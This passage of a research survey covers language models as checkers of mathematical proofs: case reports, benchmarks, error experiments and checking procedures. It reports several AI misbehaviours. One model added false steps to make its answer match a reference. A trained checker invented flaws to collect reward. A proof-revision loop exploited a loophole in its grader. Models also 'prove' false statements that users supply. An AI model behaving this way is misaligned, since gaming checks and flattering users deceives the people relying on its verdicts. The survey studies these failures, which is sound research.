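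Human readers probably missed the error partly because a property that holds with high probability is good enough in much of cryptography, so the phrase raises no suspicion. The definition and the construction also make sense when read separately. To see the problem, a reader has to remember the exact strength of the definition, notice that the construction falls short of it, and check which version the security argument depends on. The preprint was also only days old, so few people would have had time to read it that closely.

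The researchers told the model to write a review of the proof, criticise its own findings, revise the review and criticise it again before giving a final version. They did this because, in their experience, simply asking the model to check the proof often produces superficial reviews or invented errors. They also told it to mark every gap and unproven assumption.

The researchers sent the model's critique to two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who reviewed it alongside the paper and agreed that the flaw was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev then accepted the finding and stated in a red note added to the preprint that the main proof had a gap. Jain and Jin knew what the model had flagged, but this hardly weakens their confirmation, since anyone with the expertise can compare the definition with the construction.

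Jain and Jin also noted that the model flagged other, less relevant issues. Mohnblatt points out that it is unclear whether any of these were false alarms. Mohnblatt also asks whether the method works reliably on a large sample of papers and how often it raises false alarms, neither of which can be determined from one success.

### A check of a few dozen published papers

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, reports in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that over several months he used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked each flag himself, and all five mistakes were real.

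One error was in a paper by Castillo-Ramirez himself, published in *Semigroup Forum* in 2023. The paper studies transformations of a finite set that respect the action of a group. He had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in its last section was right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged the proof of Theorem 17 for describing the kernels of some of these transformations incorrectly. (The kernel of a transformation records which elements it sends to the same place.) According to the model's output, the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. His co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, had separately pointed out the same problem a few months earlier.

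Some of the other flags were more serious, because the model gave counterexamples to theorems as stated. Castillo-Ramirez stresses that if a model flags a lemma as false for n = 2 and shows why, he can verify this in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Frieder and colleagues also remark that real errors are often easy to confirm.

Five correct flags out of five is a good result, but the sample is small. A checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get five right in a row about one time in twenty. The expert review in *To Err Is Human* is better evidence of precision because it covered hundreds of flags, though it was not limited to proofs.

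The five correct flags don't show how many of the unflagged papers contain errors. Suppose the model checked 36 papers and gave 31 a clean report. If all 31 are sound, it caught every flawed paper, but if 15 of them contain an error, it caught only 5 of 20, or 25%. Castillo-Ramirez would have seen the same reports in either case. To find out, somebody would have to check the unflagged papers by other means, which would take the weeks of work that the model was supposed to save. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges that he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed and that a clean report does not mean a paper is correct.

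Misdescribed kernels, false theorems and the flaw in the SNARG paper are all semantic errors, so models can find more than surface errors. Frieder and colleagues predicted only that models would be better at finding syntactic errors than semantic ones. A few successes can't settle that, because a checker that caught nine in ten syntactic errors and one in ten semantic ones would still find some impressive semantic errors.

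### The withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

The best-known recent error in AI-written mathematics was syntactic, a sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had released them the day before, on 6 October 2026, among 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, that described progress on 372 problems. One of the three concerned Weil classes, which belong to a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses.

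*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's introduction to the collection warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete Lean proof, or had one of a different statement.

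It is not clear whether an OpenAI employee, an outside mathematician or a model noticed the error, so the case can't count as a success or a failure for any particular checker. It shows that a model capable of research mathematics can make a sign error and build on it, and that any checks OpenAI ran on these manuscripts before release did not catch it. If those checks included a model, it missed the kind of error that Frieder and colleagues expected models to handle best.

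A reader can find a wrong sign in a long argument only by redoing the calculation, as with the arithmetic errors that GPT-4 missed in school problems. The SNARG flaw was conceptually deeper, but a reader could find it just by comparing two passages.

The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% with the 14 revisions. These figures cover only the faults found within about a day, so they don't give an error rate for the collection. Few people could have read much of it in that time, since it includes a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors to find.

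Townsend was also unsurprised that one error had affected several manuscripts. Other manuscripts in the collection depend on one another too. For example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the collection. Leech and colleagues described those results as unconfirmed, so the proof could fail even if its own steps are sound.

### Biases in these reports

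People are more likely to write about a checker that found a fatal error than about one that found nothing or produced a page of wrong complaints. Suppose 1,000 people each run a checker on a flawed paper, and it catches the error 5% of the time. If the fifty or so people whose checker succeeds all publish the result and the others stay silent, readers will see about fifty successes and no failures.

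Google's researchers led the work on PAT, so they had an added reason to select favourable reports. They also helped write up both trials and chose which testimonials to print. In its terms, STOC asked authors to discuss their reviews with the organisers before sharing them publicly. The stated purpose was to improve the tool and understand its output in context, but the request may have kept some poor reviews from becoming public.

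Some successes also go unreported, because an author who repairs a proof before submission has little reason to announce that the draft was wrong. Castillo-Ramirez notes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts know of many mistakes that nobody has written down. The number of public reports is therefore a poor measure of how often checkers succeed or fail.

He asks other mathematicians to say how many papers they checked, how many flags they received and how many of those were real errors. If people replied even when they had found nothing, their answers would give a much better estimate of precision than anecdotes do.

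Errors that PAT missed become known only if somebody finds them in another way. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues observe that people rarely check the proofs in STOC submissions in full, so an error that both PAT and the referees miss could remain in print for a long time. If readers find errors in STOC 2026 papers over the coming years, comparing those errors with PAT's reviews would give some idea of what it misses. But the organisers promised not to store the drafts, so the comparison would depend on authors keeping and sharing both the draft and the review.

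## Experiments on why models accept flawed steps

Test scores show how often a checker accepts flawed proofs, but several causes could produce the same score. The checker may lack the necessary mathematics, follow a poor method, compare symbols without recalculating, or assume from the start that the claim is true. To separate these causes, researchers change one thing, such as the prompt or the apparent author of an error, and keep everything else the same. They have tested some of the proposed causes this way, while others remain conjectures.

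### Repeating and repairing the argument

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues compared four small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The researchers read these mistaken approvals and found two patterns. Sometimes the checker repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, as gpt-oss-120b did with an invalid combination of inequalities. At other times it invents an argument that the proof needs but doesn't contain, and credits the proof with it, as gpt-oss-120b did in another case. The researchers say both patterns are common in all the models but give no counts.

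The habit of filling in missing arguments is hard to suppress without causing false alarms, because a good reader also fills in harmless gaps. This habit may explain why unjustified leaps were the most common flaw in the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly accepted in tests by Kong and colleagues, though nobody has checked whether the model invented arguments when it approved those proofs.

### Twelve prompts for a small model

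To test whether small models are unable to find the errors, Naik and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed its instructions. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini, given a correct solution and the marking scheme, described the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, a programming agent, then wrote and refined general prompts, aiming for a set in which, for each error, at least one prompt would lead gpt-oss-120b to find it.

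The search produced twelve prompts. Together they led gpt-oss-120b to all but 3 of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says all but 5). One prompt tells the model to look for a small counterexample to every lemma. Another, called Proof Repair, tells it to repair the proof and reject it if any specific repair was needed, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps to find them. No single prompt found all of these errors, and the strictest, Extreme Skeptic, found 108.

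The same model found errors under one prompt that it missed under another, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the method of checking and not from a lack of ability. The figure of 137 out of 140 is a best case, though, because the agent refined the prompts on the same proofs used to score them. The researchers also inspected only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's error descriptions and used gpt-oss-120b itself to judge whether each complaint matched the description. The prompts worked less well on Qwen3.5-35B, which detected 90 of the errors, and about 85% of its detections matched the description.

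A user who doesn't know where the error is must also deal with false alarms. Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts rejects it would be worse. If each prompt had a false-alarm rate of only 10% and their errors were independent, this rule would reject 72% of sound proofs.

Strictness alone is a poor remedy for the same reason. GIMO, one of the standard prompts in the study, tells the model to check every step strictly. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many sound ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker working step by step may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem, but they did not test this. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*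 (2025) also reports large differences between prompts. After further training, a model performed about as well with an initially weaker prompt as with GIMO, so training can remove some of the sensitivity to prompts.

### Voting among different prompts

Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would work well together on both sound and flawed proofs. Their final ensemble combines twelve verdicts from a model. Five come from repeated runs of a general grading prompt, and seven from specialised prompts that, for example, tell the model to check the conditions of every theorem or compare what the proof shows with what the problem requires. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable.

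The researchers tuned the ensemble only on gpt-oss-120b, using proofs from IMO-GradingBench, but it also raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on another collection, ProofBench, from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which three repeated checks agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted fewer of the flawed proofs, about 5%.

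The ensemble's gain came from asking different questions separately, not just from more instructions or more computation. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt worked only about as well as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt twelve times and taking a vote did not match the ensemble.

This is good experimental evidence that the method of checking affects which errors a model finds in olympiad proofs. It probably applies less to errors that take specialist knowledge to find, such as the incorrect definition of a boundary piece in First Proof, because prompting a model to check a definition doesn't give it the correct one.

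### Access to the right answer

If a checker misses errors because it cannot solve the problem, showing it a correct solution should help a lot. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with 1,002 flawed solutions to school problems and 2,077 to harder ones. Six models had to name the first wrong step under three conditions: given the flawed solution alone, with a reference solution, and with a corrected version of the flawed solution.

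The model produced the corrected version itself by rewriting the student's solution with the reference as a guide, keeping the student's method and changing only what was necessary. If a student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference takes three steps without x, comparing the two requires working out which steps correspond. A corrected six-step version should match the student's up to the error.

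The table shows how often four of the models found the first wrong step. Random guessing would score 18.3% on the school problems and 9.5% on the harder ones.

| Model | School: alone | School: reference | School: corrected | Harder: alone | Harder: reference | Harder: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
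| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The reference solution helped most models, so not knowing the right answer was part of the problem. But even with it, the best model missed the first wrong step in over a third of the school solutions. The corrected version usually helped more than the reference, especially on harder problems, which suggests that models have trouble matching the steps of two different arguments. Some of this gain might come from the extra work of writing the correction, since the study has no condition in which the model does the same amount of other work.

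Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised for solving mathematics problems, did worse on school problems when given more help. When asked to correct a solution, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later so that the answer matched the reference. In one example it did this even though it could solve the relevant step by itself. Across the models, the ability to solve a problem correlated only weakly with the ability to locate the error in someone else's solution, which fits the mismatch between proving and checking in Kong and colleagues' results.

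These models are older, and none is a modern reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. All the solutions were flawed, so the study could not measure false alarms. Its results support difficulty in comparing arguments as a reason models accept flawed steps more than they support the paper's sweeping title.

### Longer solutions

The same study provides weak evidence about the effect of solution length. The school solutions have 5.9 steps on average and the harder ones 13.3, and Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that the extra steps explain the lower scores. However, the problems are also more difficult, and a longer solution has more steps that a model could wrongly pick as the error. Without a reference, GPT-4o did about three times as well as guessing on the school solutions and about four times as well on the harder ones.

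It remains a plausible conjecture that length by itself makes models miss errors in proofs. Barkallah and colleagues improved error detection by checking blocks of a proof separately, but this changes the checker's task as well as the length of the text. A cleaner test would add sound steps to a proof while leaving its error unchanged.

### Comparing digits without using the sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, examined the internal workings of four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) while the models judged texts that add two single-digit numbers. Each text states a sum and then a final answer, so three kinds of error are possible. The table shows how Qwen-2.5-1.5B did on pairs of texts, one faulty and one sound. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both texts correctly.

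| Place of the error | Example | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The sum only | 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | 60.5% |
| The final answer only | 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | 59.0% |
| Both, with the same wrong number | 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | 12.4% |

The other three models judged at least 86% of the pairs correctly when the error was in one place. All four had great difficulty when the same wrong number appeared twice, even though each could calculate the correct sum every time.

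Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to particular *attention heads*, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. Some heads, which they call consistency heads, respond strongly when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. These heads can detect that 16 and 13 differ, but they can't detect an error when both numbers are 16.

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran the model on a text with the repeated error and replaced the signals from six consistency heads with signals recorded when only the sum was wrong. They used six randomly chosen heads as a control. Changing the consistency heads was enough to determine whether the model detected the error, so their activity affects the verdict and is not just correlated with it.

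A second experiment explains why computing the correct sum did not help the models find errors. A language model processes text through a series of layers. These models compare the digits in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes readable in the higher ones. When the researchers copied the signal from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

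This is close to Frieder and colleagues' expectation that models would check form better than meaning. But a wrong sum is also a syntactic error as the term is used here, so checking whether the written steps agree with each other misses some syntactic errors too, particularly those an author carries forward consistently.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to large reasoning models. The small models had to give a verdict immediately, whereas a reasoning model can first write "5 + 8 = 13" and then compare it with the proof. Writing out the sum makes it available to the early layers, much as copying the signal did. Reasoning models still miss computational errors in proofs, but no experiment has traced these failures to consistency heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave larger models and harder mathematics to future work.

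### Accepting a false claim

A model may also go wrong before it examines any step, by assuming the theorem is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models "prove" false statements. They had GPT-5 Mini alter competition problems from 2025, and an IMO medallist refined the results and removed poor ones, leaving 504 false but plausible statements. One original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function satisfies it, although none does.

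GPT-5 did best of the ten models, producing a proof for 29.0% of the false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 37.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2%. Petrov and colleagues call this uncritical acceptance of a user's false claims sycophancy.

Difficulty was a factor for most models. On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it had not. Inability to solve the problem thus explains only part of the behaviour. Most models also did worse on proof questions than on short-answer questions, even when Petrov and colleagues matched the two groups for difficulty. Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models did better on the proof questions.

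Telling the models to check the problem before solving it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.1 points, which is more direct evidence that models tend to take the statement for granted. Most of the improvement across models came from responses that proved the true statement without telling the user that the given one was false. A checker that did the same would leave the author unaware of the mistake.

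BrokenMath mainly tests whether models can write proofs, but one of its experiments also has them judge their own responses. Two Qwen models each wrote four responses to every false statement, then chose the best by comparing them. This reduced the rate of false proofs by 5.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. The rate would have fallen much further if the models had chosen a response that did not accept the false statement whenever they had written one, so they often preferred a false proof.

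Expert graders in *QEDBENCH* (2026) reported that several models invented properties of graphs to prove a false claim about minimum spanning trees, which are networks that connect a set of points with the least total edge weight. They also reported that o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute a false statement in algebra, then asserted that the statement was correct.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made by altering claims in the abstracts of recent research papers. A model succeeds if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, so a model can be very good at proving true statements and still try to prove most false ones. However, because the set has no true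 statements, a model that declined every request would score 100%.

### Judging their own work

Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. The comparison could not show whether the models favoured their own work or lacked the knowledge to see errors that they were themselves likely to make.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then measured how often the model went on to reach the correct answer. For example, the text "The answer is 3" might appear after the question "What is 1 + 1?" in the user's message, or at the start of the model's reply. If the model succeeded 80% of the time with the user's error and 20% with its own, its "blind spot" would be 1 − 20/80, or 75%.

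The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Only the apparent source of the error changed, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct the errors but usually did not start doing so.

The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally. When Tsui presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It is still worth pasting a model's proof into a new conversation as a user's text to check it, but the model may miss most of its errors even then, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them.

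In a similar experiment, Petrov and colleagues made it appear that the model itself had proposed a false theorem. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points compared with the ordinary test.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied self-checking across many models and nine kinds of task, mostly with short answers. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. This tendency fell slightly for answers from unrelated models. Lu and colleagues conclude that checking works best across model families. This result is a correlation, and none of the tasks required a proof.

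Models' general preference for their own work seems less consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models judging general tasks, eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little such bias when models revised drafts against requirements that a program could check.

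A model that grades olympiad proofs leniently can appear to favor its own. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own USAMO 2026 proofs 85.7% of the marks, while the score after human review was 74.4%. But it overscored Claude Opus 4.6's proofs by more, giving them 66.1% when the reviewed score was 47.0%. GPT-5.4's marks were within one point of the reviewed scores for all three models it graded, including itself. The competition has only six problems, so these differences are a rough guide.

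### What training rewards

Many researchers trace these habits to training. Developers often reward reasoning models for reaching the right final answer on problems with known answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not teach a model to check proofs, because flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer. It also says that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious flaws. The explanation is reasonable, but the paper does not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without final-answer rewards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a related explanation for why models guess an answer and then verify it, but calls it a conjecture.

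Another conjecture is that models accept flawed steps because they are trained on people's preferences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a model may learn to please its evaluators instead of doing the task. Petrov and colleagues cite work outside mathematics by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to feedback that favours persuasive but untruthful answers. None of this work shows that such feedback makes models approve flawed proofs.

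There is better evidence that changing the training can change the behaviour. Tsui found almost no self-correction in several datasets used to train non-reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This supports the idea that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, although the training could also have worked if the cause was something else.

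Shao and colleagues changed the reward because their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They made the model write both a proof and an assessment of that proof, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately reports its flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. After training, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs it could not complete, but the researchers did not isolate the effect of this reward from the rest of the training.

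While training the separate checker, Shao and colleagues noticed that it could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They added a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real. The second model's average rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores were no less accurate.

*Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of true and false mathematical statements, rewarding only correct verdicts, and tested it on 200 statements of each kind. After training, the model rejected 79% of the false statements, up from 38%, but also 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5%. It had become better at telling true statements from false ones. Part of the change came from the model finishing its answers, since before training it gave no usable verdict on 38% of the statements.

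## Comparisons of checking procedures

Anyone can change how a language model checks a proof, though few mathematicians can train one. A user can split the proof into parts, run the check several times, or have the model look up the results that the proof cites. Researchers have compared such procedures with a plain check, in which a model reads the whole proof once and reports any errors it finds. Developers have also compared ways of training a checker.

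### Rewriting a proof into modules

A formal proof is easy to check partly because each line's dependencies are explicit. Barkallah and colleagues use a method they call pseudo-formalization to try to give written proofs some of this structure without translating them into Lean. A language model rewrites the proof in ordinary mathematical language as a series of modules, each with premises, a conclusion, and a proof of the conclusion. A module can inherit premises from a larger module that contains it, as a lemma inherits "let S be a vector space" from the proposition around it. It can also cite the conclusions of other modules, as long as the citations are not circular.

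The procedure for olympiad proofs has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof. Its instructions forbid it to repair the argument, strengthen a claim or add a missing reason.
2. The model compares each module with the original proof. If the meaning has changed, it tries the rewrite again, up to three attempts in all.
3. The model checks each module in a separate call. It assumes that the cited modules are correct, but it must confirm that their premises hold before accepting their conclusions.
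4. A final call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof, discards those that only the rewriting caused, and assigns the rest to steps of the original.

A user can repeat the whole procedure and accept the proof only if every run accepts it, which is pessimistic aggregation.

In one of the study's examples, a flawed solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO shows that a certain set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. This does not follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no number along with its negative, yet its elements have opposite signs. For the rewritten proof, the checker received the earlier statement along with the lemma's proof, and it rejected the lemma because the proof needed the stronger claim.

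### The theorem about context length

Barkallah and colleagues also prove a bound on the text each check requires. Suppose the rewritten proof has n modules, the text of each is at most L characters long, and modules are nested to a depth of at most D. To check one module, a model needs the module itself, the premises of at most D enclosing modules, and the statements of the modules cited in it, of which there are at most L because each citation takes up at least one character. The total is at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). This bound does not depend on n, so a proof with more modules needs more checks but not longer ones, whereas the input for checking the whole proof at once grows with n.

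The theorem assumes that the proof is already divided into short modules with shallow nesting, and that the time needed to check a module grows only in proportion to its length. The second assumption is reasonable for routine inferences, but an expert can take a day to fill a one-line gap. Under these assumptions, some transformer (the type of network behind current language models) can run the checking procedure within the stated limit. The theorem does not show that any existing model would judge the modules correctly.

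The expected gain in accuracy depends on the empirical claim that models perform worse as their input gets longer. Even if that is true, a short module can be hard to check. The incorrect definition of a boundary piece in First Proof fits in one sentence, but a checker needs a definition from another paper to see the error.

### Gains from rewriting

On the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in eight runs with either the plain checker or the rewriting method. The rewriting method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof and rejected more of the flawed proofs, but its precision on whole proofs was not consistently better.

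The advantage was clearer on research papers with errors that their authors had disclosed. For every number of runs, the rewriting method found more of the known errors than the plain checker and raised fewer flags that matched no known error. It also did better with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers, so the benefit did not disappear with a stronger model.

On the First Proof solutions, rewriting raised the share of the 24 errors that GPT-5.5 found from 54% to 66%, or from about 13 errors to 16. Precision was almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.77. Another copy of GPT-5.5 decided which reports matched the errors the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues examined eight of the matches it had credited to the rewriting method and disagreed with two. Mistakes at that rate could account for the difference in errors found, so the First Proof result is weaker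 evidence than the result on 100 papers.

To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on Hard2Verify:

- Without separate checks of the modules, a single call that received both the original and the rewritten proof still did better than the plain checker.
- Without the calibrator's judgement of which objections were real, the method did worse than the plain checker.
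- Without rewriting, a version that checked each original step in its own call flagged too few errors. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the catch rate of one plain call.

Splitting the work into many small checks therefore does not explain the gain. The calibrator may explain part of it, because on Hard2Verify it also looks for errors that the module checks missed, in effect reading the whole proof a second time.

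*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* also reports a poor result from simple splitting. gpt-oss-120b divided competition proofs into steps, judged each step with the rest of the proof in view, and accepted a proof only if it accepted every step. The published scores imply that the catch rate rose from about 92% to 99%, while the false-alarm rate rose from about 21% to 64%. As with the twelve prompts, false alarms add up when a single objection rejects the proof. A calibrator that reviews the objections can remove some of them.

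### Unfaithful rewrites

A rewrite can also hide an error. For example, a proof might misuse the extreme value theorem to claim that every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded, which is false. A model rewriting this proof might change (0,1) to [0,1], perhaps because the theorem is usually stated for closed intervals. The resulting module would be correct, so the checker would approve it even though the original proof is wrong.

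It is easier to correct a rewrite that drops a premise than one that silently fixes an error. If a premise is missing, the module check will probably flag the gap, and the calibrator can find the premise in the original. If the rewrite has fixed an error, the module can pass with no objection for the calibrator to review. In the First Proof tests, the calibrator's instructions did not allow it to report new errors in modules that had passed, so it couldn't recover an error that the rewrite had removed.

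Barkallah and colleagues tried to prevent this with detailed instructions for the First Proof rewrites. If the author asserts a step without a reason, the module must also give no reason. The model must also keep the author's disclaimers and the order of the argument, since merging steps can hide an error. A further check compares the whole rewrite with the original to find changes such as "almost every" becoming "every".

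Removing the faithfulness check on Hard2Verify made the results only slightly worse and reduced the cost by about a quarter. Unfaithful rewrites may have been rare on these short solutions, or the check may have missed them, since the same model rewrites the solution and compares the two versions. The procedure also uses the third attempt even if it fails the comparison.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

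Running a checker k times and rejecting the proof if any run rejects it can only increase the number of rejections. Suppose each run independently rejects any flawed proof with probability c and any sound proof with probability a. A flawed proof then passes all k runs with probability (1 − c)ᵏ, so the combined catch rate is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. Likewise, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

Kong and colleagues measured the effect with the specialised checker they trained for university-level proofs. On 94 proofs held out from its training, one run rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the sound ones. The table compares the result of eight runs with what the formulas predict.

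| Runs | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, measured | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| 2, if independent | 94.7% | 66.3% |
| 4, if independent | 99.7% | 43.9% |
| 8, if independent | over 99.9% | 19.3% |
| 8, measured | 85.0% | 79.4% |

Given the size of the set, the gain in catch rate may amount to only about four proofs, but the measured results are still far from the prediction. The runs mostly agreed with one another. They missed the same errors and flagged the same correct proofs, so seven more runs added few false alarms.

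The formulas fail because the chance of catching an error varies from one proof to another. If a checker catches the errors in half of the flawed proofs 90% of the time and those in the other half 10% of the time, its average catch rate is 50%, so the formula predicts a 99.6% catch rate after eight runs. Eight runs will actually catch nearly all of the easy errors and 57% of the hard ones, or about 78% overall. If the checker has no chance of catching some error, such as a wrong definition that it can't recognize as wrong, more runs won't help. A second clean report from the same checker therefore adds much less assurance than the first.

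### Voting and progressive checks

Repeating a check helps less than the formulas predict, but it can find flaws that a majority vote across the runs would miss. Suppose each run independently has a 25% chance of detecting a particular flaw. There is a 90% chance that at least one of eight runs detects it but only a 3% chance that five or more do, so a majority vote would nearly always discard the correct objection.

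Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared majority voting with pessimistic aggregation on olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Adding runs changed the results very little under majority voting but steadily improved them under pessimistic aggregation. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* tested GPT-5 on 48 proofs that all had critical errors. GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, and a majority vote over five judgements did not fix the problem.

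Huang and colleagues improved on plain repetition with a progressive check. The model first reads the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and obviously flawed proofs take only one. On all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, this raised GPT-5 mini's catch rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

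Some of those apparent false alarms identified real errors. The researchers reviewed 50 cases in which GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Pro had rejected a solution that the benchmark's experts had given full marks. They judged that 27 of the complaints identified a critical error, 15 identified a minor one, and 8 were nonsense. They judged 18 of 20 complaints from the much smaller Qwen3-30B to be nonsense. The researchers had a stake in these judgments because valid complaints supported their own method, but a specific objection to an olympiad proof is fairly easy to confirm. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the false-alarm rates of strong models, and pessimistic aggregation probably makes them reject fewer correct solutions than the scores suggest.

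### Several models, and proofs revised to pass

Evidence from judging tasks outside mathematics suggests that using different models gives fewer independent opinions than the number of models implies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges under a standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different companies.

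*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The exact figures may not apply to proofs, but they are a reason for caution when several models find no errors in a proof. Varying the instructions is another way to make the checks less similar, and prompt ensembles improved results on olympiad proofs.

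Repeated clean reports mean even less if someone has revised the proof until it passed. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call this a "cognitive well" in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, and describe a system in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another criticises it, and the first revises it. On 28 of 30 hard olympiad problems, the system ended with a proof that its own grader had given full marks in five separate calls. A second grader, which had a reference solution, judged most of these proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the first grader's instructions that the revisions had come to exploit.

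An author who keeps editing a proof until a model stops objecting could still end up with a wrong proof, because some edits only make an error harder to see without fixing it. A checker that the author didn't use during the revisions gives better evidence that the proof is correct, though it may miss the same kinds of errors.

### Training for the right verdict

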